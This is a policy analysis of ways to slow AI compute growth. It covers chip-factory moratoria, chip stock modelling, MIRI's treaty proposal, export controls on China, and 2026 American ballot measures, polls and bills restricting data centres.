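Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern Branwen's essay on slowing it starts from the cost of the factories. A leading fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, before the $32 billion expected for 2028. Only a company with enormous sales can spread such a sum over enough chips to make a profit, so each generation of technology has fewer manufacturers. About 20 companies could make chips with the 130-nanometre process of the early 2000s, and five could at 22 or 20 nanometres a decade later. (Smaller numbers mean denser circuits.)

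Manufacturers also cut costs and improve quality with practice, which favours the largest. Regulators would therefore have only a few plants to watch, and these need too much power and special construction to hide. Branwen anticipates that companies might respond to regulation by building many small fabs, but their chips would be more expensive, which would also slow progress.

Chipmaking has become more concentrated since then. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make the most advanced logic chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of them. Fab costs have risen more slowly than Branwen thought they might. Branwen cited forecasts that the cost of a fab would double every three or four years, and suggested that it could pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. From 1998 to 2028, the cost will have doubled about every seven years, before adjusting for inflation.

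Branwen's argument applies less well to China. When Branwen wrote, all the leading fabs were in the United States or allied countries. China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, now makes 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres or better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Fabs worldwide made about 280,000 wafers a month at the denser 3-to-5-nanometre level in 2025, based on Epoch AI's yearly estimate. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese companies are competing for SMIC's limited supply.

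High fixed costs keep out companies, which must eventually make a profit, but they are much less of an obstacle to a large state that considers chips vital and will pay for factories that lose money. An agreement would therefore need few signatories, as Branwen argues, but China would have to be one of them. Branwen thought China was unlikely to sign, because its government depends on economic growth and regards international agreements as part of a system biased against China.

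### Four kinds of moratorium

A "moratorium on chip factories" could mean at least four things, with very different effects.

| Version | When it would reduce new AI compute | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| No new fabs | After two to four years | Use existing fabs for AI instead of phones |
| Cap on AI chip output | After about four months | Make each chip more powerful, if the cap counts chips |
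| Freeze on manufacturing processes | When the next process would have entered production | Put more silicon in each package, or make more chips |
| Full stop to AI chip production | After about four months | Stockpiles and production in countries that refuse to join |

A ban on new fabs is the easiest to check, since satellites can photograph construction sites. It would have to cover memory factories and packaging plants as well as logic fabs, because memory and packaging have recently limited AI more than logic fabs have. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so packaging can expand much faster than a new fab can open.

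A cap on AI chips needs inspectors inside the factories, or at least reliable records of what leaves them. Inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The four-month delay in the table is the time from making a logic die to shipping the chip.

A freeze on processes would leave the fabs running but stop them from printing denser circuits. China already faces a similar limit because it cannot buy EUV machines, and it probably won't succeed in making its own until after 2030. Epoch AI expects SMIC's circuits to get only about 20% denser by 2028. But Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between 2026 and 2028, mostly by using larger dies and fitting more of them into each package. Even if Huawei achieves only half of that, chips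 could still improve a lot under a freeze on processes alone.

A full stop would end AI chip production but let fabs keep making chips for phones, cars and all other uses. The idle capacity would still exist when the ban ended.

### What happens to the stock of chips

Suppose the world has 2 units of AI chips, one from each of the past two years. Factories make 1 unit a year and every chip lasts exactly five years. The stock rises to 5 units and stays there, because each year's new chips then only replace the ones that wear out. In general, the stock settles at yearly output multiplied by the life of a chip. If production stops instead, the 2 units keep working for three years and then wear out over the next two.

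| End of year | Constant output | Output stopped | Output doubled by taking capacity from phones | Same number of chips, each year's 1.6 times as powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 25.3 |

Real chips fail at different ages, which would smooth these paths. If a fifth of the stock failed every year and output stayed constant, the stock would reach about 4 after five years and close to 5 after ten.

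The last column shows what happens if the performance of AI chips keeps growing at its average rate since 2015, about 1.6-fold a year. The stock of computing power then never levels off. A limit on the number of chips would therefore be weak, and a limit on their total computing power much stronger. But 1.6-fold is probably too high for a world without new chip factories. Part of the past gain came from putting more silicon and memory into each chip, which uses up factory capacity, and part came from doing arithmetic with fewer digits, where little is left to gain.

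AI companies used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so if logic were the only limit, existing fabs could make about eight times as many AI chips. Memory is a much tighter limit. According to CNAS, AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the memory manufacturers use to build HBM. If AI companies took all the rest, their supply would less than double, and no DRAM would be left for new phones or laptops. The doubling in the table is therefore a generous upper limit as long as memory factories stay as they are.

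A shortage would also lead companies to use their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that developers of the largest models typically stop training on a leading chip about four years after its release, mostly because better chips have replaced it. Without better chips, they would keep the old ones longer. Meta has already said it will extend the life of some older data centres because it can't get enough new servers. If chips lasted eight years instead of five, the stock in the example would settle at 8.

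The date of a cap matters more than any of these refinements. If production were capped at the 2025 rate of about 13 million H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted five years, the world's stock would level off at about 65 million. If 2026 output is 2.5 times as large, a cap at the 2026 level would let the stock reach about 163 million, roughly eight times what the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Each further year of 2.5-fold growth before the cap would raise the ceiling by the same factor.

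### Proposals and their terms

No government has adopted any of the four versions for AI reasons, and the most detailed proposals mostly avoid them too.

The bluntest proposal, and one of the oldest, is to make it illegal to build faster computer chips. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas suggested this between 2009 and 2012, by analogy with controls on nuclear fuel. Berglas reasoned that a few programmers might write an AI anywhere, but nobody can make advanced chips in a garage. *Slowing Moore's Law* records that Berglas later stopped thinking that restricting hardware could work.

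The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and smaller runs above 10²² would need its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

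Chip production would continue under this agreement. The coalition would track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, so that their owners could run existing AI models but not train stronger ones. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and describes itself as illustrative and not the work of policymakers. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips but would face stricter rules on equipment for making them. Its notes explain that a chip lasts only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave with it.

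The same notes include a fallback in which the coalition would ban all new AI chips if it could not monitor production and prevent smuggling, although this would also mean losing the chips' harmless uses. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* comes close to a freeze on processes, because it would restrict research into better ways to fabricate AI chips and into more powerful or efficient designs. MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists further options for governments, including surveillance for new fabs, a maximum number of chips per fab, and shutdowns that outsiders could verify from satellite images and electricity use.

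In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that the countries with advanced chip factories start by negotiating a treaty and creating an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would limit how much computation an AI could use, and could lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. This proposal also limits the use of chips rather than their manufacture.

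Advocates may prefer to regulate how chips are used because this preserves more of their benefits, but it requires far more inspection. Inspectors can enforce a cap on production by monitoring a few dozen factories, whereas a rule on use requires inspectors or tamper-proof hardware wherever anyone runs a large number of chips.

### Export controls as a test

The closest governments have come to a moratorium is the American-led effort to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later tightened the rules. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the controls have covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called the controls the beginnings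 of "a de facto non-proliferation regime".

China's output is very small by comparison. Epoch AI estimates these figures for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre on the best available process | 113 million | 224 million |

Memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Chinese companies had stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which held more than 10 million stacks before the 2024 rules, should run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory instead. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

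The controls did not cause all of this gap. Chinese fabs were behind TSMC before 2022 and would probably still be behind without them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Western export controls did much to hold back Soviet technology during the Cold War. The evidence that controls have held back China is more specific. A Chinese manufacturer exposes wafers several times over because it cannot buy EUV machines, and a Chinese designer puts slower memory in half its chips because it does not have enough HBM.

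The controls have slowed Chinese production without stopping its growth. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Its revenue is rising partly because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed, leaving Huawei with the customers. The state-run Global Times reported that Huawei had brought its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers also adapted by building models that need less compute.

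Finished chips have been harder to control than the machines that make them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and an American rule of 16 November 2026 targets remote access through data centres in third countries, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. An EUV machine weighs about 165 tons and comes from a single supplier, so smuggling one and keeping it running would be much harder than smuggling chips. This suggests that a moratorium should concentrate on chipmaking machines and factories.

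A moratorium in Taiwan could constrain chipmaking much faster than export controls do, because TSMC would probably obey the law, while export controls target a government that does everything it can to defeat them. China's experience with export controls is better evidence of how a country would fare if it refused to join a moratorium and lost access to foreign tools.

### Harm to everyone else who needs chips

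In 2021, a shortage of chips priced at a few dollars each left unfinished cars on factory lots and cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion. Critics of a moratorium could expect it to do similar damage across the economy. Branwen also concedes that more expensive computing would hurt poorer countries, and that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

The size of the harm depends on what the moratorium covers. A ban on all new fabs could be worst for ordinary buyers, because AI companies would continue to outbid them for a fixed supply. AI demand has already pushed memory prices so high that analysts expect the personal computer market to shrink by 11% in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13%. A cap on AI chips would instead free memory and logic capacity for other products. MIRI has replied to the objection about harm to other buyers by arguing that AI chips are easy to tell apart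 from other chips and that the spillovers would be small. This is convincing for a cap but not for a general ban on fabs. Even a cap would do some harm, since some of the chips it prevented would have served hospitals, scientists and businesses.

### If one producing country refuses

Taiwan or South Korea could gain a lot by continuing to make chips while others stopped. But neither could continue for long against determined opposition, because both rely on Dutch machines and Japanese and American supplies. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled the advanced chips, the chip factories and access to cloud computing would not need every country to join.

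A cap on chip production could work for several years without China's agreement, but a long full stop would need it. If the rest of the world capped output at its 2026 level, about 33 million H100-equivalents a year, China's output would remain lower until at least 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million a year by then. If the rest of the world stopped production entirely, its chips would wear out while China's stock grew, and China could have most of the world's working AI chips in the early 2030s.

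The coalition could put more pressure on China by refusing to service the older machines China already owns. Chinese memory makers rely heavily on ASML equipment, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, which warns that cutting them off would also raise memory prices elsewhere. The Netherlands and Japan would have to cooperate. A bill before Congress in April 2026 would give such allies 150 days to show progress on tightening their own controls before the United States acted alone, according to the think tank FDD (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States. This exposure gives China reason both to negotiate and to build its own chip industry as fast as it can.

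### Subsidies that pull the other way

Governments are paying companies to build chip factories. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion for domestic chip manufacturing, and China has heavily subsidised its own industry for nearly a decade. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply of chips, and ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

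Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, but argue that leaders may change their minds quickly after a shock and will then need a text ready to use. Subsidies also give governments some control. Companies that took CHIPS Act money had to promise not to expand advanced production in China for ten years, which is a precedent for limiting where a chipmaker may build. But that condition was meant to move factories to friendlier countries, and no government has yet asked a chipmaker to build fewer overall.

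### Who would control the supply

A body that decides how many chips the world may have, and who gets them, would hold enormous power. MIRI's draft treaty would first give this power to an executive council of the United States and China, which could admit other members. Treaty members could not sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, and the notes suggest that they might also cut off those states' online access to AI models. An authoritarian government on the council could use inspections to learn its rivals' secrets or withhold chips from its critics.

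A halt would also preserve today's unequal distribution of AI compute. Most of it is in the United States, and five hyperscalers own most of the world's total. Newcomers would have to buy or rent from the hyperscalers. If a cap raised chip prices, much of the extra profit would go to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which Epoch AI says are already the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned.

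Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider it smaller than the risk on the current path, where whoever builds superintelligence first could gain far more power than any chip regulator. Control of chips is also already concentrated. The US government decides which countries may buy Nvidia's best chips, and TSMC decides which customers get scarce capacity. This reply is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely in the next decade or two, because they would be accepting a powerful new authority in exchange for very little.

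A simple cap on total output would need less authority than MIRI's plan, because the regulator could leave sales to the market and would not have to inspect what buyers did with their chips. The richest companies would get most of the chips, as they do now.

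## Whether voters and governments would restrict AI building

Americans voted on data centres dozens of times in 2026 and almost always chose to limit them. Most of those votes applied to only one town or city. New York and Texas paused some state permits, but Congress has not come close to passing a national halt. No electorate has voted on limiting chip factories.

### Opinion on living near a data centre

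The Pew Research Center asked 10,548 American adults about data centres in July and August 2026. Six in ten said they would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area, including 54% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares the answers with those from January, when Pew asked some of the same questions.

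| Share calling data centres "mostly bad" for | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30% | 49% |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% |
| Tax income for the area | 12% | 21% |

Other polls put opposition at between 46% and 76%, partly because some make it easier to stay neutral. Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports that when Gallup asked about a data centre for AI in March, nearly everyone took a side, with 71% against and 27% in favour. Fewer people (53%) opposed a nuclear power station. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed and a quarter chose "neither". Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) gives the lowest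 figure, with 46% against, 26% in favour and the rest on neither side.

The highest figures come from polls of voters rather than all adults. Heatmap's August poll of registered voters found 75% opposed (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026), and an NBC exit poll in November found 76% (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

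A Harvard survey in November 2025 scored support for data centres from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), and the average was 0.51, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

### The ballot measures

Voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 local data-centre measures they had decided by 13 November, according to a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more votes were due in December. Forty-one of the 47 measures were on the ballot on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. Opponents of data centres lost only one of these, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments, including data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center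 development*, breaks down the other 40.

| Result on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved another binding limit, such as a zoning rule | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a binding measure that would have helped a data centre | 6 |
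| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |

Half of the 40 results were therefore bans or pauses, and nine had no legal force.

Press counts differ because journalists count different things. Only 27 of the 40 were restrictions or statements that voters approved; in the other 13, voters defeated something the industry wanted. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) counts places instead of measures and gives at least 38. One place can hold several votes, and Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four separate rezonings. Lichtenberg cites Redbud Consulting's count of 44 places. Redbud's list, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centres. Applying that rule takes some judgement, since a few measures cover any very large development.

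The 98% success rate overstates how hostile the whole country is to data centres. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures known by September on the ballot (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*), so the places that voted tended to have organised opponents. Still, the margins were large, and several Ohio bans passed with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

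At least one of these places, the Ohio city of Piqua (population 20,000), matters for compute because Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts there. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Piqua's voters removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project and approved an outright ban. If Meta lost the site and built nothing in its place, the loss would equal about four weeks of national construction at 18 gigawatts a year.

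### Texas, Georgia and Ohio

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms and took the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio from Republicans. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules on data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoria, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

It is hard to tell how many votes data centres changed. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but ABC News reports that the subject was not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, since a voter can call data centres a major factor and still care more about food prices. Candidates thought the subject was useful. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans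 on them by more than three to one.

Texas has the most at stake. Two of its sites under construction, Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, would together use 8.2 gigawatts, nearly half of what the country might add in a year. Its outgoing Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused permits before the election. Stanciuc says Abbott gave the order to the state's environmental regulator on 21 September, while Pogorelec puts the moratorium in August. Gina Hinojosa, who beat him, campaigned for a moratorium that would last until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

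| Winner | Promise | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Hinojosa, governor of Texas | A moratorium until new state laws pass | Appoints environmental commissioners, but only as their six-year terms end; needs the legislature for new laws |
| Keisha Lance Bottoms, governor of Georgia | A statewide pause on construction | Can influence state environmental permits; needs the legislature for a general ban |
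| Democratic majority on Georgia's Public Service Commission | Relief from rising electricity bills | Sets the main utility's rates and approves its power plants, but does not issue building permits |
| Sherrod Brown, senator for Ohio | A tougher line on data centres | One vote in the US Senate, and no say over Ohio's permits |

Hinojosa will inherit a regulator whose commissioners Abbott appointed. Democrats won the Texas House but not the Senate. The regular legislative session ends in mid-2027, and the next begins in January 2029. If the two chambers can't agree, a moratorium that stays in place until new laws pass could last for years, or a court could decide that the governor never had the power to impose it. Ohio and Georgia also have at least one Republican chamber, so their new governors will need Republican votes.

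State law also affects whether local opposition can lead to bans. Texas and Michigan residents support a state ban at similar rates, but only one Texas county has banned data centres, compared with 12 in Michigan, according to researchers at Caltech. Texas counties have little power over how owners use their land. The researchers also found proposals for bans in at least 18 state legislatures, many of them stuck in committee.

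New laws are most likely where Democrats won full control of the state government in November, as they did in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, began the campaign opposed to any moratorium but changed his mind under pressure from his Republican opponent. After winning, he talked about making developers disclose their energy and water use, requiring community support and protecting other customers from the costs, which would be much milder than a ban.

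Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If those states blocked all of it for a year after current projects finished, and none of it moved elsewhere, the world would lose about a third of that year's compute additions, with 72% of new chips going to the United States. The world would end the year with about a fifth less compute than on trend, a delay of nearly three months. If half of the blocked capacity moved elsewhere, the delay would be about six weeks.

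### What opponents object to

The polls give a fairly consistent ranking of people's stated reasons, though the questions differ too much for exact comparison.

1. **Electricity bills.** In a June survey, 58.8% said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if someone proposed a data centre nearby, according to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026). When the advocacy group behind Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* asked people to pick the more worrying of two issues, they chose utility costs 64% of the time.
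2. **Water.** Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, and 18% mentioned water use. As many mentioned energy use, and another 15% mentioned higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.
3. **Noise.** Gallup counted it together with air and water pollution, and 16% of opponents mentioned one of these.
4. **AI itself.** Gallup found that most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI, but these were well behind worries about resources.
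5. **Local jobs.** Pew found that 24% thought data centres were bad for them. More often, jobs are a reason for support, and 55% of Gallup's supporters mentioned them.

People's stated reasons may not be what drives their opposition. In the Harvard survey, an overall judgement about quality of life in the community predicted opposition nearly three times as strongly as any other belief. The link with electricity prices shrank by about half once the analysis accounted for people's other beliefs. But "quality of life" is vague, and someone who already dislikes a project may answer that it would make the town worse.

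Researchers disagree most about how much of the opposition is about AI. In an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, people judged warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants on their own merits, but judged a data centre as part of the AI industry (*Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Fortune that some opponents with none nearby see blocking data centres as the way to stop AI (*Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one*, 2026). Data centres are now less popular than coal plants, which do far more harm to their neighbours (*The American people really hate data centers*).

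The researcher Andy Masley, by contrast, looked at several polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms explain most of the opposition to data centres and that beliefs about AI explain little, according to a summary of his work in Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. He noticed, though, that an AI data centre polls worse than an ordinary one.

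The Annenberg survey is the best evidence for Masley's view. Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in about four months, while views of AI hardly changed. Heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than people who never used it, yet 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. If fear of AI were the main cause of opposition, the difference between those two figures should be much larger. Distrust of AI companies may still make people slower to believe a developer's promises about noise or water.

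None of these polls separates fear of losing control of very capable AI from dislike of technology companies or worry about jobs. Counting the 46 ballot victories as votes against a fast takeoff would be a mistake.

### A data centre that pays its own way

If opponents care mainly about their bills, a developer can win some of them over by paying for its own power. Route Fifty reports overwhelming support for making data centres cover their full electricity costs and any new infrastructure. A temporary pause also had strong support. A permanent state ban was less popular, but supporters outnumbered opponents by 20 percentage points.

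Oregon law makes data centres that use at least 20 megawatts pay their share of grid costs, and the state's largest utility raised data-centre rates by 30% while cutting household rates by 1.3%, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills*. A 200-megawatt campus running at full power all year would spend roughly $140 million on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a 30% increase would cost it about $42 million. The chips and building cost more than $2 billion a year in interest and lost value. The increase would add less than 2% to that, too little to change how much compute companies build.

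Developers could also pay residents to accept a data centre. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who did not support a local data centre how much money would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Giving $10,000 to every resident of a city the size of Piqua, about 20,000 people, would cost $200 million, or 2.4% of the price of a 200-megawatt campus. Such sums are small for a hyperscaler, though half of those surveyed wanted more than $10,000, and people may ask for more when the offer is real.

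A settlement over bills, water and noise would therefore let most of the buildout continue. People who want to stop AI would have no reason to accept the settlement, but they would lose many of their allies.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new AI data centres nationwide. Unlike most local bans, it is openly about AI. Sanders spoke about lost jobs, the concentration of wealth and the risk that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI.

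The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to make sure that AI products were safe before release, that workers shared in the gains, and that data centres did not raise electricity prices or damage communities and the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of computing hardware to countries without similar protections, which would make it harder for companies to move the blocked chips abroad. Congress would have to agree on several hard questions in AI policy to pass these laws, so the pause could easily last for years.

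The bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. It will expire with the current Congress at the start of January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and many Democrats prefer regulation to a ban. President Trump strongly supports data centres and could veto a bill, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A national moratorium before his term ends in January 2029 is very unlikely without a major shock.

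### Bills that restrict models instead

Three other proposals in Congress would regulate AI models rather than buildings. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
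| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to directly limiting takeoff speed, and it has a Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a fast takeoff could be over by then. The MONITOR Act's approval rule applies when a company releases a model, so a company could still use an unreleased model for its own research.

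None of the three bills would reduce the stock of chips. If the government blocked a model, its developer could use the same chips for something else. The bills would therefore cost the economy less than a construction ban, but they would depend more on inspectors who can recognise a dangerous model in time.

### Objections to a moratorium, and replies

Some of the criticism comes from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder" that would probably concentrate wealth further, and argues instead for democratic oversight of how AI develops. A construction ban could favour those who already own data centres, because they could charge more for scarce compute. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez can reply that their pause ends only when Congress has passed laws to share the gains, which would give companies that want to build a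 reason to support those laws.

Centrists usually want better terms for the towns that host data centres. Third Way's *What's in it for me* finds that people don't trust companies or government to protect their interests, and argues that both must rebuild that trust. Supporters of a pause answer that developers lost people's trust by breaking promises, and that towns can bargain better while building has stopped.

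Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, warned in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that communities could miss out on tax revenue or payments from technology companies. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the places where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

Allison Schrager, an economist who writes for Bloomberg, argues that restrictions reduce growth and that a state has little real control over technology, since another state will build what it refuses to. This objection is strong against New York's pause, much weaker against a national ban, and weaker still against a national ban that also restricts chip exports.

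### Economic growth

Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, estimates that AI investment accounted for about 65% of American economic growth across three quarters of 2026. He adds that the true share is probably "somewhat smaller" after subtracting imported chips and equipment, but that AI is still the largest source of growth.

GDP measures what a country produces, so a chip imported from Taiwan adds to American investment but not to American output. If all AI spending had the same mix as Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, and all the computing equipment came from abroad, 68% of that spending would not count towards GDP and AI's share of growth would fall to about a fifth. Some of the equipment is American, so the true share should be between a fifth and two thirds.

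Just holding AI investment at its current level would end its contribution to economic growth, because only an increase adds to growth. A ban that cut investment in half would subtract from growth, and falling share prices could make households spend less as well. A president or governor who imposed one would risk a recession that voters could easily blame on the ban. This risk is probably the biggest obstacle to a national ban, and it grows with the industry.

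### China

Supporters of the buildout argue that a pause would let China take the lead in AI. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which co-sponsored the poll reported in Route Fifty, says a country cannot lead in AI while opposing data centres, which he compares to highways.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead. Since 2022 about seven times as much AI compute has gone to the United States as to China. If American compute stopped growing and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little over two years. Export controls would probably delay this. A one-year pause would reduce the American lead without ending it, but an open-ended pause could eventually end it unless China agreed to stop too.

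Voters seem less worried than politicians about data centres moving overseas. In May, the Rainey Center, a policy institute, asked whether the country should put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centres went overseas. Forty-eight percent said yes, and 28% preferred making it easier to build at home. The gap had doubled since February. More of Annenberg's respondents also expected AI to hurt the US in its competition with China than to help it.

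### Federal power and industry money

Congress could take decisions about data centres away from states and towns, as it has done for other infrastructure. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, for example, a city can decide where mobile-phone masts go but cannot ban mobile service altogether. A similar law for data centres would undo most of the restrictions that voters passed in 2026.

The president can do less alone. He can speed up federal permits and offer federal land, as the Energy Department did in 2025 at sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. But most data centres stand on private land and need local permission. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump asked for a federal law to override many of them, but explicitly exempted state rules on data-centre infrastructure. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to go further than he did.

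Leading the Future, an AI-industry political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent millions on 2026 races from South Carolina to Arizona, but Ruddock reports that its network achieved little. The industry's money may have more influence in legislatures, where companies can lobby over the details of a bill after voters have stopped paying attention.

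### If a takeoff became visible

Opinion could change again if AI began to replace workers or cause disasters. The Stanford political scientist Andy Hall expects a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). A two-point rise would mean about 3.4 million more unemployed Americans. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House of Representatives, called the 2026 revolt an "early tremor" of a much larger one.

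The pandemic closures of March 2020 are the best recent example of how fast governments can stop economic activity. The World Health Organization declared the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. California ordered residents to stay at home on 19 March, and by early April more than 40 states had done the same. Pennsylvania stopped most construction for about six weeks. Congress passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion on 27 March. American output fell by about 8% in the second quarter, and unemployment rose from 4.4% in March to almost 15% in April.

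Governments accepted all this within a month. If the economy was growing by 2% a year, losing all of the 65% of growth that Slok attributes to AI would cost 1.3% of GDP in a year. The cost of a ban could therefore quickly stop mattering if enough people were afraid.

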